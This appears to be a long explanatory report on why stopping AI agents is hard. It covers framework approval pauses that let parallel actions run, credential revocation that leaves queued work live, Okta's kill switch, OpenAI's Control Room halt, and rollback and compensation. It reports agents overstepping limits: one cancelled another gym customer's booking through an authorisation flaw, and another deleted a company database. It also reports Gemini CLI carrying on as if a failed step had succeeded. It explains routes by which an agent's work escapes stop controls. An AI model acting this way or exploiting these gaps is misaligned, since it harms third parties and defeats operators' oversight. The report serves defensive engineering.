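The first two columns count only runs in which the model requested the consequential action. The rates in them also depend on how Khan accessed the models. Through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models almost never requested two tools together, even when both were harmless. The table therefore uses rates he measured through the developers' own services for Gemini and DeepSeek, and through a company that hosts the model for Llama. The GPT-4o and Claude rates come from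 OpenRouter, but smaller trials through the developers' own services gave similar results.

The consequential action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. Every time a model requested the risky combination, the framework carried out the action before anyone could decide whether to allow it. In tests of GPT-4o on two other frameworks, the action ran during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on the JavaScript edition of LangGraph.

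These figures come from a test workflow that put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. If the pause had come before the action, the action would presumably have waited, as all 363 did in the random workflows. The 18% is therefore a fair warning to developers who expect one pause to hold everything, but it is much less relevant to those who require approval for each risky tool separately. OpenAI's documentation, for example, states that when a tool call needs review, the run records an interruption "instead of executing the tool".

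Khan also looked for the pattern in tasks he had not written. He used τ-bench, a published benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. The model requested a write that would need approval in 71 of those turns, and it never requested a lookup in the same turn. The models usually gathered information first and then made their changes one at a time. Claude never requested more than one write in a turn, but GPT-4o requested two or more together, which is more dangerous, in nine of its 52 turns with a write.

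That result suggests that most everyday runs would be safe, but only because of how the models usually behave, which can change with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of task that each required two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. He chose those tasks because they invite this pattern, so the 100% is no more typical than the zero. But tasks with several writes are fairly common. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two writes.

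Khan found a little supporting evidence outside the laboratory, in 13 public bug reports from other people that match the failures he demonstrated. Six describe repeated work, five describe trouble with parallel approvals, and two describe cancellations that did not stop the work. None of the parallel approval reports describes someone discovering that an action had run while they were deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice this failure because the rejection appears to succeed, but Khan's demonstrations are the only direct evidence he offers for it.

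All the models in these tests are now old, and the two with the highest rates, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. Newer models may combine actions more often, because doing several things at once saves time, or less often if their developers have trained them to be careful. The results for the frameworks don't depend on the model, but they can change with each framework release.

### Whether the frameworks have changed

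The frameworks have changed since July. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* shows LangGraph for Python at version 1.2.22 in November, 15 releases after the one Khan tested. When he checked, LangGraph's maintainers had merged a partial fix for resuming after a single pause and closed three related bugs, but a request to properly handle several pauses at once was still open.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, surveyed the stop controls that newer releases offer. They worked from official documentation and the released software and did not repeat Khan's tests, so the survey cannot settle whether an action beside a paused one still runs. It does suggest that cancellation has changed little:

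- In LangGraph 1.2.16, cancelling a run stops the program working on it, but a tool call may already have started.
- In version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's framework, cancellation reaches async tools the next time they wait for something and does not stop other tools.
- CrewAI 1.15.28 has limits on time and on the number of rounds, but no command to stop or cancel a run.

The same weakness exists in the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to outside tools. Zhan and colleagues report that under its July 2026 version, a tool provider that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". They conclude that stopping work already under way mostly depends on whether the code doing it responds to the request, and that only killing the process forces it to stop. Yue's experience fits this, since she finally stopped her agent by killing its processes.

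A company can run Khan's tests on its own version of a framework and could repeat them after each upgrade. The tests use only a few ordinary functions and a log, and they need no paid access to a model.

### Whether a durable workflow engine solves the problem

Developers who read these results may consider switching to a durable-execution engine, which runs long business processes and records the result of every completed activity so that a process can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, the engine that people most often suggest.

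Temporal solved one of the four problems. In the test, a process completed an activity and waited for approval. The tester then shut down the program running the process and started a new one, which read the recorded result and did not repeat the activity. In the shop example, the customer would have received only one refund.

Temporal's other results resembled those of the agent frameworks. An activity running while the workflow waited for approval took effect before the decision. Activities that exceeded their time limit still finished and took effect. Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to heartbeats, the regular signals an activity can send to show it is still working. A cancelled activity that sent heartbeats therefore stopped, but one that didn't still took effect.

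Khan doesn't count these as departures from Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and gives no indication that waiting in one branch pauses the others. A company that rebuilt an agent on Temporal would prevent repeated work, but it would still need some other way to hold actions while an approval is pending.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's own remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every action must pass before it takes effect. The developer puts a few lines of code, called a wrapper, around each tool that changes something. Before it acts, the wrapper sends the gate the name of the run and a key for the action, such as "refund for order 1234". It goes ahead only if the gate answers "release". The gate follows four rules, one for each promise:

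- It holds any action marked as needing approval until a person decides.
- It refuses an action that a person has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- It refuses an action that it has already released once under the same key.
- It refuses everything from a run that someone has cancelled.

The last rule prevents the late refund. The tool may keep preparing the payment after the cancellation, but the gate rejects its request to send it.

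SoundGate's first rule holds only marked actions. It doesn't freeze the whole run during an approval, and it releases unmarked actions immediately. The shop would therefore have to mark both the refund and the confirmation email, and the manager could then see and reject both. A framework that can require approval for each tool may be able to do this without SoundGate. The other three rules are harder to reproduce in a framework that restarts steps or cannot interrupt its own tools.

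Khan's argument for placing the gate outside the framework starts from the cause of the approval failure. If a framework runs actions in parallel and a pause holds only its own branch, he argues, there are three possibilities. The framework can make the other actions wait, which loses the speed of running them in parallel. It can let them run during the pause. Or a check that the framework doesn't schedule can examine each action just before it takes effect. A framework could include such a check itself, but Khan prefers a separate program because one gate can serve several frameworks, and a company doesn't have to rely on each framework's developers to release and maintain a fix.

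In the 1,200 live runs, no consequential action took effect when the same requests went through SoundGate. It also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks, and it held an action during an approval wait on Temporal. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, with no change to the frameworks' code.

A gate that refused everything would also score zero, so Khan checked that the gate let legitimate work through. GPT-4o handled 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with the gate set to approve every write automatically. All 20 writes the agent submitted went through. The gate added about 1.1 milliseconds to a typical write and 3.3 at most, in tasks that lasted over half a minute. Each of the shop's refunds, which involves three writes, would take about three milliseconds longer.

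The gate is slower if its decisions have to survive a crash, because it must save each one to disk before responding. On Khan's computer, that typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds. That delay is trivial for a payment that a person has spent minutes considering, but it could matter for a program that makes thousands of small changes one after another.

Twenty writes are a small sample, and Khan both designed and tested the gate. He did check its core unusually thoroughly, using mathematical proofs about a model of its logic and millions of randomised operations on the real program. He found two faults that ordinary testing had missed. One let the gate release a held action twice if the agent resubmitted it without the approval mark. A company that writes its own gate could easily make a similar mistake, even in a short program.

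### What the gate depends on

SoundGate protects only the actions that reach it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool works as before, without a warning. Khan acknowledges this limit, and thinks the main effort in using a gate is searching a large codebase for every tool that can make a change, which takes much more work than the 22 lines.

An agent that can run any command could also bypass the wrappers by contacting another system directly, as PocketOS's agent did with Railway. The operating system can close most of these gaps. Khan ran the Python frameworks in an environment where programs could reach only the gate over the network. A tool without a wrapper then failed with an error when it tried to contact anything else, so a forgotten wrapper stopped the agent's work instead of letting an unapproved action through. He implemented this protection only on Linux, and it covers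 only network actions. Stopping an agent from damaging files on its own machine requires separate restrictions, which he also demonstrated.

The gate also needs each refund to keep the same key across retries. If the software generates a new key for each retry, the gate treats every attempt as a new action and may release them all. A key based on the order number avoids this, though the shop would need a different key for a second, intended refund on the same order.

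Finally, when the gate is unreachable, the wrappers block every change the agent tries to make. For refunds that is probably the right choice, since a late refund does less harm than an unapproved one. The gate also can't recall an action it has released. Reversing the action requires a compensating one, such as asking the customer to return the money.

### Stopping outdated output in the model server

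A related problem arises earlier, in the server that runs the model. When a user changes the instructions partway through a task, the agent's software normally cancels the old request and sends a new one. The server may still be working on the old plan, and text it has already produced may be waiting in a queue. *Serving a Revisable World*, by Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), describes RETIRE, a system for handling this leftover work.

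RETIRE gives each plan a version number. When the agent's software replaces a plan, the server immediately withdraws the old version's permission to deliver output and checks the number again at delivery. Old work may take a little longer to finish, but the server doesn't deliver its results. The server also keeps what the two plans share, such as the code the model has already read, so the new plan can start sooner.

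In 18 trials with ordinary cancellation, 170 tokens (pieces of words) from the old plan still reached the user's side after the plan changed. None did with RETIRE. Zhang and colleagues also replayed a busy two minutes from a record of real coding agents, in which users interrupted three tasks 24 times. Ordinary cancellation delivered more than 40,000 outdated tokens, while RETIRE delivered none. In a separate test, the new plan's first output arrived 17% sooner with RETIRE.

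This could prevent some unwanted writes, because a tool call is also model output. If a refund request is still in the server's queue when the user withdraws the task, RETIRE would discard it before the agent's software could act on it, but RETIRE cannot stop a request that the software has already received. Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to that software, so the shop would still need a gate, or a framework whose cancellation works, to stop a refund that a tool had begun to prepare.

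## Why revoking an agent's credentials does not end its work

Khan's gate and NVIDIA's RETIRE work inside the software that runs the agent or its model. An administrator can also revoke the agent's credential so that other systems refuse its later requests. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the agent's work can continue after revocation.

### An order that goes through after the agent has stopped

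In their central example, an agent has made a reservation with an outside provider and queued a message for a worker, a separate program that will act on it later. An operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has ended. But the message is already in the queue, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

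Suppose the shop's agent also restocks kettles. At 10:00 it reserves 500 kettles instead of 50 with a supplier and queues a message for a purchasing worker, a separate program, to confirm the order. At 10:02 an employee notices the extra zero and stops the agent in all three ways. At 10:05 the worker reads the message and confirms the order using its own login. The supplier accepts the order because the request is valid and nobody has stopped the worker.

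Each of the employee's three signals was accurate, but none of them covered the queue:

| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation is confirmed | The software handling the task accepted the request to cancel, or tried to act on it | Sub-agents, queued messages and prepared transactions can still take effect |
| The token is revoked | The service that issued the token no longer treats it as valid | Tokens derived from it may still work, and other systems may rely on an earlier check or have already accepted the work |
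| The process has ended | One program is no longer running | Work can continue in remote tasks, queues and scheduled jobs |

The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. Zhu and Wang point out that software can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. After a remote system accepts the task, messages may remain in a queue that survives restarts. Once the task is running, it may have passed credentials to other programs. Near the end, the cancellation may arrive at the same moment as the final transaction.

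### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revoking a token may not even stop its use immediately, because one service issues the token and other systems, such as the payment company's, decide whether to accept it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, describes a trade-off between two ways of checking a token.

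In an offline check, the payment system reads the permissions and expiry time in the token and verifies the issuer's digital signature. This is fast because the payment system contacts nobody else, but it therefore can't detect a revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revoking such tokens "extremely hard or even impossible". In an online check, the payment system contacts the issuer every time it receives the token. It can refuse the first request after a revocation, but every request has to wait for the issuer's reply. Subramanian and Sengupta think this delay is usually worth accepting.

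A company can also keep offline checks and shorten the life of each token. One suggested lifetime is about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new token. If an administrator has cut off the agent, the issuer refuses the request.

The table applies these options to the shop's refund agent, which makes 60 writes a minute to issue 20 refunds. It shows the worst case, in which an administrator revokes the token just after the agent receives it.

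| Token | Longest use after revocation | Most writes in that time | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, checked offline | 60 minutes | 3,600 (1,200 refunds) | 1 renewal an hour |
| 5 minutes, checked offline | 5 minutes | 300 (100 refunds) | 12 renewals an hour |
| Any length, checked online at every write | None | 0 | 3,600 checks an hour |

If the revocation came at a random moment, the average would be half the worst case, or 1,800 writes with the longer token and 150 with the shorter one. With the five-minute token, however, the agent would also lose its access within five minutes if the issuing service broke down. The shop could combine the methods by checking the token online for refunds and offline for harmless lookups.

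These figures assume that the administrator also blocks renewals. If the agent can still obtain new tokens, revoking the current one only interrupts it. A token with no expiry date can keep working indefinitely after it is revoked if the systems that accept it check it only offline. An agent that nobody uses any more may still hold such a token.

A short token lifetime would not have prevented the kettle order, because the queue accepted the message while the agent's token was valid and the worker confirmed the order with a different credential.

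### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and shared workers

Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a user who asks an agent called Atlas to plan a holiday on a budget of $5,000. Atlas derives a second token from its own and gives it to a flight agent, Skyway, which can use it to reserve seats costing up to $1,500. The user can revoke Atlas's token as an emergency stop, but the airline will keep accepting Skyway's token unless it also checks Atlas's. Checking the whole chain of tokens takes longer with every agent in it, and it doesn't release seats that Skyway has already reserved. Someone would have to do that separately.

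Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can also carry on with an old plan after the main agent has adopted a new one. They add that a queued message can outlast its approval, and that copied data can remain available after the agent loses access to the source. If the refund agent has passed customer addresses to a sub-agent, revoking both agents' tokens does not delete the sub-agent's copy.

Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook because nothing may be running when the operator checks. Suppose the shop's agent sets up a job to email discount codes every night, and the scheduler runs it under the scheduler's own account. Revoking the agent's token does not stop the job, which will keep sending codes every night until somebody finds it. Zhu and Wang warn about such forgotten sources of new work. A company that empties its queues but misses the scheduled job will find new messages in them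 the next day.

The operator could disable everything the agent has used, but that would include the purchasing worker, which may also be ordering stock for other teams. Leaving the worker alone would let the wrong order through. Zhu and Wang propose recording whose authority each piece of work depends on, so that the worker can stay on while the system blocks particular orders:

- If the order depends only on the agent's authority, it stops.
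- If a warehouse manager has independently authorised the same order, it can continue. The system must first confirm that the manager's permission is current and formally move the order to that permission, without enlarging it.
- If the order needs authority from both the agent and the manager, it stops because one of the two is gone.

The formal step in the second case prevents anyone from preserving the agent's work by relabelling it as the manager's. Zhou and Zhang describe a related system, VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent grant remains valid. Zhu and Wang also track what the agent had already started before its access was revoked.

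### A shutdown that the target systems confirm

In outline, Zhu and Wang's protocol works like this:

1. **Stop issuing new authority.** The issuing service permanently retires the agent's current authority. It then refuses to issue or extend any token that depends on it.
2. **Make every target system refuse the old authority.** Each system that can complete a consequential action, such as a payment or an order, begins rejecting requests that depend on the retired authority.
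3. **Account for work in transit.** Each message passed between systems has a unique number. For every message sent, there must be a record that the receiving system accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
4. **Report the result.** The answer is that the old authority can cause nothing more, that some work is still live, or that nobody can tell.

The first step alone would leave the kettle order in the queue. The second would block it, provided the system that places orders began refusing the agent's authority before 10:05 and could detect that the order depended on the agent. In the original example the supplier received only the worker's login, so the shop would have to attach the agent's authority to the queued message and have the worker pass that authority on.

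The third step is needed because accurate reports from two systems can still miss an order passing between them. One system might check its outgoing queue just before sending the order, and the other might check its incoming queue just before the order arrives, so both would correctly report an empty queue.

In the fourth step, missing evidence always leads to an "unknown" result. If the supplier's system doesn't reply, even after a long wait or many retries, the result is "unknown" rather than confirmed, so the operator knows to phone the supplier.

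A target system may accept actions between the first and second steps. The protocol requires a receipt for each of these actions but does not undo them. Suppose the first step took place at 10:02 and the supplier accepted the kettle order at 10:03, before the second step. The shop would have a record of the purchase but would still need to cancel it.

The protocol needs a complete list of the systems that the agent's work can reach, and each system must be able to refuse the old authority and report what it accepted. Many outside services probably can't do both. Zhu and Wang prove that other evidence cannot replace these capabilities, because a service that still holds a late action may look exactly like one that does not. If such a service never provides the required evidence, the result can remain unknown forever. A company would therefore find it easier to start with systems it controls,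 such as its own order database.

### The late-effect tests

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran it through 17 cases. In the most important ones, a worker had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The worker then confirmed a cancellation and attempted the action anyway.

| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | It took effect both times |
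| Cancellation and a cut in new authority | 1 | It took effect |
| Cancellation, the cut and refusal at the target | 2 | The target blocked it both times |

The target also blocked the late action after a restart and when a second program tried to act on records it had loaded before the cut. In two cases with missing evidence, the software correctly returned "unknown". A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

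The cases were identical apart from the intervention, so refusal at the target must have caused the different results. But the whole test suite ran locally, used harmless records in place of real actions, and involved no live company system, payment service or real agent. The tests therefore show that the method works in Zhu and Wang's own software, without showing that a payment company could adopt it.

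They also did not test token revocation or the end of a process. They base their case against relying on those signals on how queues and credentials work. One possible sequence, like the kettle order, is enough to disprove the claim that the three signals guarantee a stop, but it doesn't show how often such sequences occur.

### When a receipt for the revocation comes too early

Getting every system to refuse an agent is harder in a large company, where agents may reach their tools through many gateways. A gateway is a program that checks each call before passing it to the tool, often using its own stored copy of the agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

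1. The issuer records that it has revoked the agent's authority.
2. It places a notice of the revocation in a queue.
3. A receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway begins refusing the agent and returns a receipt.
6. No action by the agent takes effect during a fixed observation period.

An administrator's screen might say "revoked" after any of the first four, although every gateway could still be letting the agent through.

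Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 rented cloud servers. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways, and the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the revocation looked successful to the issuer. Its four gateways kept accepting the agent's authority, and 112 of 225 test writes took effect, each creating a file or a database row.

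The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on newly built servers. No writes got through when the connection worked or after the researchers restored it. The 112 writes were those assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice.

In a further test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 calls the agent then tried across its runs. When the revocation notice reached the receiver but not the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes took effect. GPT-4.1 mini is an old model that passed the benchmark's check in only four of the experiment's 60 runs. A newer agent might make many more or fewer changes, but a gateway with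 a stale permission would still let its calls through.

A revocation may be incomplete even after every gateway has sent a receipt. Liu and colleagues examined eight simulated cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted a stored notice as completion wrongly approved the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt still wrongly approved five, because an action had already gone through, evidence about actions was missing or the observation period had not ended. Their own monitor made no mistakes, but they also wrote the cases. Once the monitor has recorded a forbidden action, a late receipt does not erase the violation.

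Sending the notice by a second route does not automatically repair a failed delivery. In one test, the issuer treated a notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so a receiver that later asked for pending notices would not have found it among them. Liu and colleagues suggest that for high-stakes work, a company could pause an agent's new calls until the gateways' receipts arrive, or check each call with a central service. Both would slow legitimate work. Their monitor's results cover only the gateways on its list and the period it observed, so an unlisted gateway could still accept the agent.

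### What Okta's kill switch does

Companies can already buy tools that cut off many credentials from one place. Okta, one of the larger suppliers, sells software for managing logins and permissions. Its *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) describes a feature that lets an administrator end sessions and revoke tokens across connected applications. Without it, staff might have to log in to each application and find the right account while the agent kept working.

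In March, Okta (2026) announced a way to revoke AI agents' access. Okta promises in its press release that it "can instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent departs from its purpose or unexpectedly reaches sensitive data. On its product page, Okta describes an off switch that instantly revokes rogue agents' access, though it also says the product replaces permanent credentials with short-lived tokens.

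An undated Okta support article describes a slower procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. This prevents the agent from getting new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If the refund agent held a new 60-minute token and the administrator forgot to revoke it, the agent could make another 3,600 writes.

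According to the article, unusual behaviour does not trigger the kill switch. Customers who want a fast response have to set up their own alerts and written instructions for staff, although Okta plans to add automatic triggers. If a fault occurred at night, the shop would still need someone awake to receive the alert and follow the instructions.

The two accounts are compatible if "instantly" refers to how fast Okta acts once an administrator gives the order. How quickly the agent then loses access depends on how each application checks tokens and learns of the revocation. None of these descriptions covers work that another system has already accepted, such as a refund in the payment company's queue.

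### OpenAI's 35-second limit

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure applies to research workloads, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping jobs, including those that train and evaluate agents. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), once the system marks a job as stopped, the servers that run the model refuse the job's next request for output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store earlier permission checks for a short time. OpenAI has therefore made the same trade-off as a company that accepts short-lived tokens. It is trying to reduce the delay, with the aim of stopping jobs immediately.

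Unlike a stop message, this control works without the agent's cooperation, because an agent cannot choose a new action without output from its model. The servers also refuse requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it. However, a fault in Control Room could halt all the research that depends on it.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time taken to detect a problem. Monitoring models can shorten that decision, since 凤凰网 reports that they check a model's reasoning and actions and can pause a job directly when the risk is serious. If the refund agent ran under a similar system, it could make up to 35 more writes at its usual pace after the order to stop. The delay is also long enough for a deletion like that of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

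The 35-second limit also covers only the model's output. A script that the agent has already started can keep deleting files without any further output, and a payment company can still process a refund it has accepted. The script has to be stopped on the computer running it, and the refund at the payment company. The limit also doesn't apply to OpenAI's public services, which have separate shutdown procedures. A business whose agent uses an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that its own stop order will take effect within 35 seconds.

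## Undoing an agent's changes and the damage a sudden stop can do

Stopping an agent immediately still leaves its completed changes in place, and the agent may be unable to reverse them. An Australian man known as Andrew learned this in August 2026, after asking OpenClaw, the agent Summer Yue had used, to book his gym classes. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) reports that the agent booked classes weeks earlier than the gym normally allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, also asked it for a better place. The agent discovered that the booking software let any user cancel another user's reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through.

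Andrew moved up to third on the list and asked the agent to put back the customer it had removed. The agent replied that it couldn't, and that the customer would have to rejoin at the end. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent attributed this to the software's authorisation rules. The software apparently checked who was adding a customer but not who was removing one.

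The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about the case on 11 August. According to the notice, Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD advises people to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly when these may affect other people or outside services. The notice relies on an ABC News report, which relied on Andrew's account. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age noted considerable public scepticism about his story.

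If the account is accurate, even a faster stop would have come too late, as at PocketOS. The gym's staff could perhaps have restored the other customer's place, since they control the list. Whether a change can be reversed depends partly on who is trying to reverse it.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. The shop's agent could take actions in all of them:

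- Idempotent actions change nothing outside the agent, such as looking up an order. (Programmers also use the word for writes that are safe to repeat.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. If the agent flags an order for inspection, it can remove the flag.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. If the agent emails a customer the wrong delivery date, it can send a correction.
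- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of the customer table is an example.

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A usable backup makes a deletion reversible, which is why Railway's offsite copies mattered so much to PocketOS. How easily a payment can be reversed also depends on its direction. The shop can refund a wrongly charged customer, but it needs the customer's cooperation to recover a mistaken refund.

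Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes the instructions partway through a task, and argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If the agent has only read data or made reversible changes, it can adapt easily. If it has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

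The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. It implies that a company that wants to be able to reverse an agent's actions has to improve the agent's tools, because a better model cannot unsend an email. The company could add a cancel command to a booking tool, for example, or have the agent leave irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues also measure how adaptable a task is by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. This measure can mislead because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. A task with nine tools that qualify and one that sends email scores 0.9 even if the agent sends a thousand emails.

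Their algorithm for handling a change of instructions works in four steps:

1. Go through the completed actions in order, and have a model check whether each compensable or irreversible one still fits the new instructions.
2. At the first conflict, keep everything that came before it.
3. Undo or compensate for the conflicting action and everything after it, as far as possible.
4. Remove that part of the work from the agent's conversation and plan the rest again.

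In one test, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal. The algorithm kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and replanned the rest. One drawback is that replanning also covers later actions that are still valid. If the agent had booked a photographer after sending the proposal, the algorithm would have cancelled that booking too.

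The main experiment used simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs for each method. In every run, the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action and then immediately received a new instruction that contradicted that action. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Average score | Score when the user withdrew a requirement | Completed steps discarded |
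|---|---|---|---|
| Know it from the start (an ideal case) | 3.79 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 3.46 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| Add it to the conversation and continue | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0 |

The algorithm scored about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work, but it used about 17% more tokens. Restarting did better when the user withdrew a requirement, the change most like a partial stop. The timing favoured the algorithm, because it usually had only one action to reverse. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the algorithm scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the instruction (2.08).

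The results are better evidence for the claim about reversibility than for the algorithm's value. The algorithm's average score was 3.70 when every tool was idempotent or reversible, and between 2.84 and 3.06 when some were not.

### An agent halted between the charge and the order

Suppose the shop's agent also takes orders by email. For each one, it charges the customer's card, records the order so the warehouse will ship it, and sends a confirmation. An operator halts the agent after it charges a customer €40 for a kettle but before it records the order.

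| Response | Payment | Order | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | €40 charged | None | The customer has paid for a kettle that nobody will send, and the shop may not know |
| Finish the step, then stop | €40 charged | Recorded | The warehouse ships the kettle, but the customer gets no confirmation |
| Stop, then compensate | €40 charged and refunded | None | The customer waits for the refund, and the shop loses the sale and perhaps a fee |

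Finishing the step leaves the tidiest records, so it suits a planned stop, such as one for maintenance. The shop has to decide in advance that the charge and the order belong to one step, and it needs ordinary code that can complete the step without another decision by the model. Finishing is a bad choice if the charge itself was wrong. If a fraudster placed the order with a stolen card, for example, finishing the step would also ship the kettle to the fraudster.

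Stopping and then compensating follows a 1987 database technique called a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into small transactions, each with its own compensating operation. In the kind of system that *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) describes, a failed step changes nothing, so only the steps that succeeded need compensating. Here the shop has to refund the charge but has no order to cancel.

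If the agent had also recorded the order, the sequence of reversals would matter. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Atomix that compensates for actions in reverse order of dependency. The shop would therefore cancel the order before refunding the money, so that the warehouse did not ship a kettle that had already been refunded.

Before refunding a customer, the shop has to find out whether the charge went through. It can give the refund request a fixed identifier, like the keys in Khan's gate, to keep a retry from paying the customer twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) points to an existing method in which the receiving system also keeps a lasting record of the requests it has completed.

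The refund also requires write access, so the agent cannot issue it once an operator has revoked its token. A separate program with its own credential should therefore handle refunds and other compensating actions.

Another reason to keep the agent out of the repair is that it may be wrong about what it did. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one into the folder that didn't exist, which deleted them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly suggests that such an agent could do more damage by attempting a repair.

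The shop can also make an immediate stop less harmful by having the agent record each order as "awaiting payment" before charging the card. A halt then leaves an entry that staff can match against the payment company's records. These entries matter more when many copies of the agent are running. Halting 50 copies at once could leave 50 customers charged for goods they won't receive, and without the entries the shop might not find out until the customers complained.

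### Checkpoints and what they restore

Compensation deals with one action at a time, while rolling back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier state) reverses many changes at once. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a checkpoint whenever the model is about to choose its next move. Each checkpoint includes both the agent's conversation and the state of the files in its workspace.

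An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. The system also reads the results of earlier tool calls from a log instead of running the tools again, which avoids the repeated refund that Khan found in LangGraph.

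Zhuang and colleagues tested a rewinding system on 82 long engineering tasks, such as repairing a software library and preparing the files that go with it. The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also had the agent continue 50 failed runs, each from the same point with and without the system. It recovered in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without.

Removing parts of the system shows why the files and the conversation have to go back together:

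| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent no longer had any record of changes that were still in its workspace.

Many agents have this problem. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that the LangGraph and LangChain frameworks save only the agent's logical state, so restoring it does not undo the effects of commands the agent has run. If an operator returns such an agent to yesterday's checkpoint, any files it has changed since then stay changed.

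Even a complete AgentRewind checkpoint covers only the workspace, so the system cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. If the agent has emailed a customer, the company cannot delete the message from the customer's mail server by restoring its own files. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) similarly notes that removing conversation turns from the prompt undoes "neither a file write nor an outbound request".

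A rollback can even make the agent send a second email, because the restored conversation may not show that it sent the first. A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. If a manager approved one €10 voucher and the agent was then rolled back to a point before it used the approval, it might issue a second voucher without asking. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes earlier research that identified these two problems and called them action replay and authority resurrection. The shop should therefore keep its records of sent messages and used approvals where a rollback can't change them.

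Some leftovers are harder to see, such as the working copy of a conversation that the server running a model may keep to save time. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a copy left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the restored conversation no longer contained text from that attempt. Rebuilding the copy fixed all 25 cases.

*Mnemosyne* (2026) pairs every restore with steps that compensate for effects outside the system. After a rollback, the shop would also go through its list of emails and payments sent since the checkpoint and decide which need a correction or refund.

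### Holding actions until somebody has checked them

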